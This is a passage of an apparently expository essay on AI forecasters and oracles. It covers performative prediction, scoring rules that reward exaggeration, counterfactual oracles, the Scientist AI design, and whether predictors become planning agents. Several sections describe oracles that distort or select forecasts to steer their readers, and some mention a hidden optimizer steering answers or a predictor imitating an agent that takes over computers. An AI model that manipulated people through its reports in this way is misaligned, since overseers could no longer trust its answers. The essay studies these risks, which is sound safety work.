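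The comparison is also weak because the Grants Council gave the same grant to five of those 17 projects, including Silo, according to Optimism's list of awards. Near the cutoff, the analysis therefore compared two projects that both had grants. The results of the 12 projects that got nothing from either side show how projects fared without a grant, but not how those 12 would have done with one.

Council members also said they had received little more than a list of names, and one suggested that a random selection would have made a better control group. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect applications as usual. A random selection would also have shown what grants do for projects that neither side favoured.

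Butter's next contest, for the exchange Uniswap, used real money. Four lending services competed in July 2025 for a $100,000 grant, with the outcome measured a month later. The grant went to Morpho (Uniswap Foundation, 2025). Real stakes may have made the traders more careful, but the three losers again got no grant, so the contest couldn't show whether Morpho was the best choice.

### AI forecasters

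How far to trust an AI model's conditional forecasts depends first on how accurate such models' unconditional forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the institute reported a squared error of 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Extrapolating from earlier progress, it expected models to catch up in late 2026. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so superforecasters may well have lost the lead they held in 2025.

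Conditional forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for any outcome. Whatever the truth is, a forecaster's probabilities should satisfy

P(A and B) = P(A | B) P(B).

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a city closes its schools, a 25% chance that its hospitals overflow if it does, and an 18% chance that both happen. The last figure should be 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%. Someone who could trade with the model at these prices would make a certain profit of 8 cents:

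| Trade | Closed, overflow | Closed, no overflow | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 ticket on "closed and overflow" for 18 cents | −82 | +18 | +18 |
| Buy a called-off bet on overflow if closed for 25 cents | +75 | −25 | 0 |
| Buy a quarter of a $1 ticket on closure for 10 cents | +15 | +15 | −10 |
| Total, in cents | +8 | +8 | +8 |

Daniel Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They tested the conditional rule along with simpler ones, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

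However, consistent forecasts can still give bad causal advice. In the lockdown example, the forecasts of 64.4 deaths with a lockdown and 28 without one are consistent, but following them would lead to the wrong policy. The check can even count against a model that gives the right causal answers. A lockdown happens in half of the futures, so the two conditional forecasts should average to the plain forecast of 46.2 deaths. The observational figures do, but the interventional figures, 42 and 60, average 51. A model that treated "if the government locks down" as an intervention would therefore look inconsistent, although it had only answered a different question.

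Randomised experiments come closest to testing interventional forecasts. They assign options at random, so a forecast of the outcome given an option is also a forecast of what the option would cause. They also try each option on a comparable group, so researchers can observe the outcomes of the options that would have been rejected after a decision market.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could forecast the results of 70 experiments. In each experiment, researchers had shown different messages or questions to randomly chosen groups of Americans and compared their answers. GPT-4 predicted how people of various backgrounds would respond, and the difference between its average answers for two groups was its forecast of the effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation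 between forecast and result was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. It was 0.90 for studies that had not been published and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

This is direct evidence that a language model can predict what an intervention will do, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But a high correlation mainly means that the model can distinguish large effects from small ones. Doubling every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged. A health board deciding whether to close schools also needs to know the size of the effect, because it has to weigh the hospital cases prevented, whether 150 or 300, against the lost lessons.

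The experiments were also much simpler than most policies. They measured what people said in a survey shortly after reading something, whereas school closures affect a whole city for weeks, and people adapt to them. FutureSearch's forecasts of company earnings with and without a new chief executive are closer to a real policy question. But the outcomes will not be known until 2029, and even then each company will have results for only one of its two options.

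## Forecasts that change what they predict

A policy forecast often reaches the people it describes, unlike GPT-4's forecasts of experiments, which the participants never saw. A health board might ask how likely the hospitals are to overflow if it closes the schools. The question specifies what the board does but not how the public reacts to the forecast, and that reaction can change the risk.

Economists and sociologists have studied this problem for almost a century. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern's work on economic forecasting in 1928. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named it performative prediction, meaning a prediction whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts.

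### One solution, several or none

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces, and let f(p) be the probability of the event once people have heard p and reacted. The function f is called the reaction function. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the announcement, that is, if

f(p) = p.

Suppose the board closes the schools. If it announced that there was no risk of overflow, the actual risk would be 45%. Every 10 points of announced risk persuade enough people to stay at home to lower the actual risk by 5 points, so announcing a risk of p produces an actual risk of f(p) = 0.45 − 0.5p. Announcing 45% would lower the actual risk to 22.5%, making the forecast wrong. The only self-consistent forecast is 30%, because announcing it would produce an actual risk of 30%.

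A self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a jump in the result. The graph of f must then meet the line where the actual probability equals the announced one. Economists proved this in 1954, in reply to claims that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. If the actual probability also always changes by less than the announced one, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast.

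When people react more strongly, there can be several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's formula for the reaction gives these results:

| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement |
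|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

The forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all correct if announced. The 80% forecast is unstable, because if the oracle announced 79%, the actual chance would be slightly below 79%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast would bring it down to 10%. As with the self-fulfilling stock market forecasts, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should report.

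There may also be no solution. In Hudson's hospital, where extra care cuts certain patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%, the staff give it only if the forecast risk is above 70%. If the oracle announces 90%, the patients get the care and only 20% die. If it announces 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. No forecast is correct, because f drops from 90% to 20% once the forecast passes 70%, so it never equals the forecast.

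The hospital can escape this loop by asking for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. The answers, 20% and 90%, stay correct when the staff read them. Hudson argues that conditioning on the action removes the performative effect, because a prediction influences the outcome through the action. This holds for the hospital, where the forecast changes only the staff's decision, but not for the health board, where the public also reacts to the forecast. Even in the hospital, an oracle could still give a false forecast for one option to steer the staff away from it.

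The hospital could also make its response gradual, for example by giving extra care with a probability equal to the forecast risk. Then f(p) = 0.9 − 0.7p, and the self-consistent forecast is about 53%. This forecast would be accurate, but nearly half the patients would go without care that could have saved most of them.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty for a self-consistent forecast p is again p(1 − p). For the founder, this is 0.09 at 10%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. An oracle that picked the forecast with the lowest penalty would never pick 80%, and the forecasts of near-certain failure (10%) and near-certain success (90%) would tie. If the highest solution were 85% instead of 90%, its penalty would be 0.1275, and the oracle would pick the 10% forecast.

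Rubi and Johannes worry about this preference for predictable outcomes in a very capable oracle, because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under a hostile AI's control.

The forecast with the best score may not even be self-consistent. In the example with one solution, the board's forecaster can do better than the honest answer of 30%:

| Announced risk of overflow | Actual risk | Expected quadratic penalty |
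|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 0.205 |
| 45% | 22.5% | 0.225 |

A slight exaggeration frightens more people into staying at home, which makes overflow rarer and so easier to predict. This improves the forecaster's score by more than the error in the forecast lowers it. The exaggeration happens to help the hospitals here, but the scoring rule would reward it just as much if it made rarer an event that the city wanted.

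The founder's oracle would have a stronger reason to exaggerate. Announcing either 0% or 100% would make it wrong by 5 points but cut its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.05. In the hospital, the most accurate and best-scoring forecast available is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care, and without that care 90% of the patients die. The expected penalty is 0.13 for this forecast and at least 0.41 for any higher one.

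Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

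They also show that, for a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the error is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the distance between the announced probability and 50%. In the overflow example, this limit is 0.5 × 15 points, or 7.5 points, which equals the gap between 35% and 27.5%. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain by misreporting. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10.

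A special scoring rule can make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no events if its designer knows a limit on how strongly people will react. But the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues say an expert could have to be rewarded with millions of dollars when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes were high. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the special rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

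All these results concern a forecaster who takes the effect of the announcement into account when choosing it. Training a model to fit historical records doesn't directly reward this. Hudson lists four ways it could arise anyway:

- The model searches for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets select models that have scored well in use.
- A model trained only on history generalises in this way once its forecasts start to influence events.
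- Developers build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment to reduce errors.

### Retraining on the results

Research on performative prediction distinguishes two goals. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after people have reacted to it, so steering their reactions may reduce its error. A performatively stable model would not change if its developers retrained it on the data that resulted from its use. For a single probability forecast, stability is the same as self-consistency.

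The simplest way to look for a stable model is to publish a forecast, observe what happens, fit a new forecast to the results and repeat. This gives a different pattern in each of the three examples:

| Example | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|
| Overflow, starting at 45% | 45%, 22.5%, 33.8%, 28.1%, and eventually 30% |
| Founder, starting at 40% | 40%, 31%, 23%, 17%, 14%, and eventually 10% |
| Hospital, starting at 90% | 90%, 20%, 90%, 20%, without end |

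*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition under which this process settles on a unique stable model. The loss function, which measures the model's errors, must be smooth and sufficiently curved, and the data must respond only weakly to changes in the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a stable model may not exist when decision makers act on a threshold, as the hospital does. Even if one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard when feedback is strong, which means researchers do not expect any efficient method to solve the problem in general.

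Developers can almost always reach a stable result if they are willing to draw at random from several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that many common learning methods lead to such a mixture. In the hospital, the oracle could announce exactly 70% for five patients in seven and slightly more for the other two. The first group would get no extra care and 90% of them would die, compared with 20% of the second group. The overall death rate would be 70%, so the forecasts would look right on average and developers would see no reason in the data to change them, even though most patients would go without the care they needed.

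Retraining at least removes the reward for steering, because each new forecast treats the previous reaction as given. The solution it reaches then depends on the first forecast. The founder ends up at 10% if the first forecast is 40%, and at 90% if it is 85%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting an oracle choose the solution that gives it the best score, though that doesn't help a founder who ends up at 10%. They also prove a similar result for prediction markets. If no trader has much weight in the market, prices settle close to a self-consistent forecast, because nobody gains much by shifting the market's forecast.

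### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about a measurable quantity, and the oracle records its answer.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever read this answer. This is an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
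4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read its answer.

The reward is S(F, o) if the erasure E happens and zero otherwise, where F is the quantity and o is the answer. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E[F | E], the expected value of the quantity when nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is never rewarded for an answer that somebody reads.

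Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned its ordinary profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for the others. For a company with an ordinary profit of 6, the network learned to forecast 6. When people saw that forecast, the actual profit was 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

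Heitzig objects that an answer based on the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" describes a situation its readers are not in. They know the premise is false, and if the outcome depends on what they believe, the forecast will be inaccurate.

Publishing forecasts can reverse which policy is better. Suppose the counterfactual forecasts, which assume that no forecast is published, are 600 hospital patients with the schools closed and 900 with them open. The board publishes both figures. If it closes the schools, people are reassured by the forecast of 600 and take more risks, and 650 end up in hospital. If it keeps them open, parents are alarmed by the forecast of 900 and keep their children at home anyway, and only 580 people end up in hospital. A board that cared only about hospital patients should therefore have kept the schools open, even though both counterfactual forecasts were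 correct.

In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) defends counterfactual answers because they are easy to interpret. Everyone understands the question of what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast, whereas knowing where a self-consistent forecast might lie requires a very good understanding of the structure of the world. Armstrong also suggests comparing the two kinds of forecast to see how much influence the announcement has. For the company, they are 6 and 10.5, a sign that the published forecast would itself cause much of the outcome it predicts.

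Counterfactual answers are most useful if the board can keep them private. The board's question already specifies what it will do about the schools, so if nobody else hears the forecast and the board changes nothing else in response, the world without an announcement is close to the real one. But a public body may not be able to keep the forecast secret for long, and once it is public, Heitzig's objection applies in full.

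The training also has practical drawbacks. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. To train it on closures, the board would sometimes have to close the schools without seeing the forecast. Those closures might still happen mainly in bad winters, so erasure doesn't remove confounding.

People will also want to know an answer that has been erased. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first will learn to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but has to account for the other's published forecast. If one oracle first forecast 6, the other would predict 7.8, the first would then predict 8.9, and so on up to 10.5, the self-consistent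 forecast that each was designed to avoid.

### Training without a stake in the consequences

In the Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues, the predictor forecasts what will happen when people do read its answer, but the design aims to give it no reward for what happens. The predictor has to answer questions such as "How likely is the startup to succeed if the system announces 90%?" It treats the announcement as an intervention rather than as evidence, so the answer is f(0.9).

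A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to announce. It looks for a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking the announcement into account. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none qualify, it can choose the forecast with the smallest gap between the announced probability and the predicted result.

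Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it never favours a predictor because of what would happen when people used its answers. Developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select predictors by such consequences, whether real, predicted or desired. They train on a fixed set of data. If they later observe the effects of a forecast, they can include those effects as ordinary facts in the data for a new predictor.

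The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers relabelled in the same way. The training objective J must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ),

and each step of training must be just as likely after relabelling the predictors before and after it. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, training then can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of them.

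Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The published forecast sets the chance that it moves right, within limits of 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting moves to the right whenever it was below +5 and to the left whenever it was above. But because left and right are interchangeable under the prior, a consequence-invariant predictor that gives a 70% chance of moving right at +3 must give a 30% chance at −3, so it can't push the marker towards +5 from both places.

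The predictor could still steer the marker to zero, because mirroring leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's language can express. They require only the training process to be invariant, because a partly trained predictor may make uneven errors that break the symmetry.

Under the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar training losses, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in any such group. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that would require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards those harms. Neither number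 can be calculated directly in practice, so the theorem doesn't establish how safe any particular system would be.

The wider argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to produce harmful forecasts, and that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the design's guardrail. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors influencing one another, or larger systems that use a predictor to act. Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that a model might encode information that doesn't appear in its verbal output.

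Some self-fulfilling forecasts need no coordination, which exposes a further gap. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. A single announcement of 90% could therefore ruin the bank even though the forecast was correct. The scaffold has to protect against this. It can select the 10% forecast, or withhold a forecast that would raise the predicted risk of a harm its designers have specified.

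The number of deaths then depends on the criteria for choosing a forecast. In the hospital, the forecast with the smallest gap is 70%, which is 20 points too low because 90% of the patients die when it is announced. A scaffold that prioritized reducing harm could announce 71%. Only 20% of the patients would then die, but the forecast would be 51 points too high. Choosing between these criteria is a value judgement, which the design moves from the predictor to the people who write the scaffold's rules.

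### Reporting a range chosen by a rule

Heitzig doesn't try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. Heitzig thinks the danger is that the oracle can choose among several correct answers, and proposes that it report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines completely.

To apply the rule, the oracle needs to estimate how people would react to any set C of probabilities it might report. Call the resulting probability f(C). For the empty set, which amounts to refusing to answer, f gives a baseline. Readers who receive a set may also settle on some smaller part of it and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting any part of it:

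C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies this equation. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that one exists, even if f has jumps.

Suppose the hospital gives extra care only if every probability in the report is above 70%. If the oracle gives no answer, the patients get no extra care and 90% die, so the set must contain 90%. The hospital might act on 90% alone, in which case the patients get extra care and 20% die, so the set must also contain 20%. If the hospital acts on 20% alone, or on both numbers, it gives no extra care and 90% die. The oracle therefore reports "20% or 90%". This is correct, but the hospital would learn more by asking two conditional questions, one assuming extra care and one assuming none, because the answers would also show which number goes with extra care.

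For the founder, the answer is simpler if the oracle may report only an unbroken range. Heitzig's baseline is 40%, and we assume that people react to a range as they would to its midpoint. The range starts at 40%, but announcing 40% would lead to 31%, so the range has to extend down to 31%. Announcing 31% would lead to 23%, and so on, until the range runs from 10% to 40%. Heitzig proves that the range always runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach, as long as a higher announcement never lowers the result and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than its individual values would.

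If "nobody reads the answer" and "the oracle refuses to answer" both leave the founder with a 40% chance, the three remedies compare as follows:

| Method | Report | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 31% |
| Scientist AI, if the scaffold treats failure as the harm to avoid | 90% | 90% |
| Heitzig's range | 10% to 40% | 18% |

Heitzig's report is correct, and the oracle had no choice in it, but the founder would have been better off not asking. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version, which gives a range that must include every self-consistent forecast. Here that range is 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help most investors. Someone still has to choose between the two versions, but they can do so in advance, without knowing which outcome the choice will favour.

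Heitzig suggests that the scaffold in the Scientist AI design could use such a rule instead of audited human judgement. Both approaches need good estimates of how people would react to announcements that the system never makes. Heitzig leaves open how to obtain these estimates, because outcomes can be observed only for the announcement that people actually receive. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need them because it learns only from cases in which there was no announcement.

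## Whether comparing predicted outcomes is planning

Planning here means choosing what to do by searching through possible actions and comparing their predicted outcomes. When a health board asks for forecasts and takes the option with the fewest expected patients, people make the final comparison. A few lines of code could make it instead, and the code would then be planning, even if the predictor it uses only answers factual questions.

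### From one comparison to a full search

Let U be the outcome measure, written so that higher is better. A program that consults a conditional predictor and takes the best option picks

a* = argmaxₐ E[U | do(a)],

which means the option a with the highest expected U if someone brings a about. This is planning one step ahead. To plan further ahead, the program only needs more forecasts.

Suppose the board closes all schools in January and can reopen them after three weeks. It uses the earlier score, in which a patient counts as ten pupils below the reading standard and lower is better. It asks how likely the number of patients is to be low after three weeks, and what the final score will be in each of four cases:

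| Patients after three weeks | Chance | Score if schools reopen | Score if they stay closed for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 60% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Many | 40% | 16,000 | 13,000 |

Staying closed for six weeks whatever happens has an expected score of 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 13,000 = 11,200. Reopening whatever happens scores 11,800. The board does best to reopen if there are few patients and stay closed if there are many, which scores 0.6 × 9,000 + 0.4 × 13,000 = 10,600. The board can work out this plan, which reacts to events, from five factual answers.

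The same method works for any number of steps. Let h be everything that has happened so far, o the next event, and V the best expected result from that point on. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | h, do(a)) V(h, a, o).

At the last decision, the program compares forecasts of U directly. It then works backwards, as the board did when it settled the second decision before judging the first. With ten options at each step, the number of forecasts grows quickly:

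| What the program compares | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| One decision | 10 |
| Five decisions, all fixed in advance | 10⁵ = 100,000 |
| Five decisions, with one of two events after each of the first four | about 1.68 million |
| Five decisions, made one at a time with the predictor's help | 50 |

The third row consists of 10⁵ × 2⁴ = 1.6 million forecasts of the final outcome and 84,210 forecasts of intermediate events. FutureSearch paid about $30 for 16 conditional forecasts of company earnings. At that price, 100,000 forecasts would cost about $190,000 and all 1.68 million would cost about $3.2 million, which a government could afford.

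The last row uses a nested question: "If the board does this now, and makes every later decision by asking this same question, what will the final score be?" Ten such questions at each of five dates are enough. But to answer the first ten accurately, the predictor has to work out what the program will choose later, so the predictor now does most of the search.

### Tools that recommend and agents that act

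In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could work like Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, and a user who dislikes the suggestion can ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it isn't instructed to maximize anything through what it displays.

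Karnofsky's tool plans, by the definition above. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called it a "planning Oracle" and argued that the simple description leaves out several hard parts, one of which is the search for plans. Google Maps does not check every route, and no program could check every possible plan for a city, so the program needs shortcuts, which influence the plans it finds. Good predictions don't remove this difficulty. Anyone can work out what a given series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but by Yudkowsky's account it took researchers about 30 years to find a program that solves any cube in at most 20 moves.

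Choosing what to display is also hard, because any plan has many possible explanations and the program has to select one. If it selects the explanation that it predicts will lead to the fewest patients, it may overstate the danger of open schools so that the board closes them, which makes the display itself an action. If it selects for accuracy alone, people may still be unable to check the explanation, just as they can't check a chess computer's full reason for a move, which is a tree of billions of positions.

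Bengio and colleagues also separate forecasting from choosing. Their predictor forecasts what people and other AI systems will do, including how they will plan and deceive, and the separate scaffold program decides what to do with the forecasts. They suggest that a system shows intention if it reliably produces a result that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A program that searches 100,000 plans and carries out the best one would show intention by this test, even if its predictor would not, and their safety argument does not cover such a program.

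The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that the separation will last or achieve much in the meantime. A route planner controls no cars, but so many drivers follow it that it changes traffic across a city, and giving each driver the fastest route can make everyone slower. Human approval also takes time. If it takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. In chess competitions for teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

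A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The tool may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan could be to let it act.

A stronger objection is that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. This goes too far. Suppose the predictor forecasts 600 patients with the schools closed and 900 with them open, and somebody secretly changes the decision rule from "take the lowest" to "take the highest". An honest predictor that learns of the change still forecasts 600 and 900, so the schools stay open. An agent that wanted few patients would swap the two figures to keep the schools closed. An agent's answers depend on how people will use them, because it chooses them for their effects. (Forecasts that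 influence the public are an exception, since even an honest predictor has to take that influence into account.)

### Disagreements about words and about risk

Some of this dispute would disappear if everyone used the same definitions.

| Question | About | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does a tool that ranks actions plan? | Words | Whether planning includes carrying out the plan |
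| Are a predictor and a selection rule together an agent? | Words | Whether an agent can leave the acting to people |
| Would the predictor distort forecasts to bring something about? | Risk | How developers trained it |
| Will people notice a bad recommendation? | Risk | How much time and knowledge they have |
| Will people keep approving plans themselves? | Risk | What they lose to competitors who don't |

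On the last question, events so far support Gwern's view. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were focusing on agents that plan and act by themselves. This is evidence about what companies want to sell, but it doesn't rule out that a health board would be safer with a predictor. A board that decides once a winter also loses little by spending a day on the recommendation.

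The risk also depends on how far ahead the program searches and how many forecasts it compares. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to stop an AI system from forming complex and dangerous plans. Someone comparing three forecasts and a program searching millions are both planning, but the program is far more likely to find a plan, good or bad, that nobody had thought of.

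### Planning inside the predictor

Accurate forecasts may require some planning even if nobody asks for a plan. Suppose the board wants to know how many patients there will be if it closes the schools but still allows private tutoring. Tutoring companies will look for ways to run classes under the name of tutoring. A forecaster who can't find the same loopholes will predict too few patients. To forecast what capable people or AI systems will do, a predictor has to search their options as they would, or have learned shortcuts that lead to the same answers.

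Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model an agent without being one. In the tutoring example, the search serves the companies' goals, and the only output is a number of patients. The predictor does not need to prefer any particular number.

This reassurance is weaker when the answer is a long text. "What plan will the country's most capable AI adviser send to the board?" is a factual question, but a perfect forecast of the plan is the plan itself, including any harm the adviser intends. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, assume a predictor that makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never chooses one to make later ones easier. They expect such a predictor not to try to take over the world's computers, unless it is predicting an agent that would. They compare that case to a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence,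 who shouldn't be trusted either. Gwern thought dangers of this kind were mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating an agent.

A predictor must also allocate its computing time, for example by choosing which part of a document to examine and when to stop. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI system needs goals to do this, even if it only answers questions. Karnofsky replied that powerful software already does such things without becoming an agent. Choosing which evidence to examine is different from choosing what should happen in the city, but it is hard to verify that a large neural network does only the first. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden optimizer inside the network could in principle steer important answers while giving coherent explanations. They count on such coordinated errors being rare.

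### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even an honest predictor makes mistakes, and choosing the option with the best forecast tends to favor options whose forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose ten options would each lead to 700 patients. The forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 50 patients. The board will pick the option with the lowest forecast. On average, that forecast will be about 623, but the actual number of patients will be 700.

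*Optimizer's curse* is the usual name for this effect, which *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. For n equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the expected error of the top option is σ × mₙ, where

mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against the popular approximation √(2 ln n), which gives 3.53 for 500 options when the correct value is 3.04. In the example:

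| Equally good options | Expected error of the best-looking one, in standard deviations | Its forecast, if every option leads to 700 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 658 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 623 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 538 |
| 100,000 | about 4.4 | about 480 |

A search through five-step plans would do somewhat better than the last row, because plans with the same first steps share some of their errors.

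The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In their *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment was 0.85 when the true values were equal, 0.54 when they were one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they were two apart. The original paper had reported 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a mistake in the simulation, which made the effect seem to shrink much faster than it does.

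Auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

If all forecasts are equally uncertain and there is no other information about the options, the option with the best forecast is still the best choice, though less good than it looks. When some forecasts are less certain than others, the curse can lead to the wrong choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Anyone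 who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 contains.

The remedy is to move each forecast towards what is typical for similar options, and to move uncertain forecasts further. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If m is the average result for similar options, τ the standard deviation of their true results, and σ the standard deviation of the forecast's error, a forecast v becomes

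m + k(v − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose that measures against winter infections typically lead to 700 patients, with a standard deviation of 50:

| | Forecast | Standard deviation of its error | k | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar measure | 640 | 25 | 0.8 | 652 |
| New measure | 600 | 100 | 0.2 | 680 |

The correction reverses the ranking. If m, τ and σ are right, it also removes the average disappointment. Each corrected figure is the expected result given the forecasts, and the board chooses using only those forecasts, so choosing adds no further bias.

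The board may not know m and τ, and a bad guess would replace one error with another. Organisations that make many similar decisions can estimate them from past results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, did this at Meta, which overestimated the effects of product changes it had selected for launch after randomised tests. Their method adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment and reduced the bias more than existing methods did. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision maker's aim. A company that wants an accurate estimate of the winner's effect may need a different method from one that wants to minimise its losses from picking the wrong option.

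Shrinking forecasts towards a common average does not fix a bias that affects some options more than others. *Decision System Engineering* points out that the option with the best forecast is then chosen partly because of its bias. If project teams overrate their own plans, as at Google, a company that compares their forecasts will tend to fund the most overconfident team.

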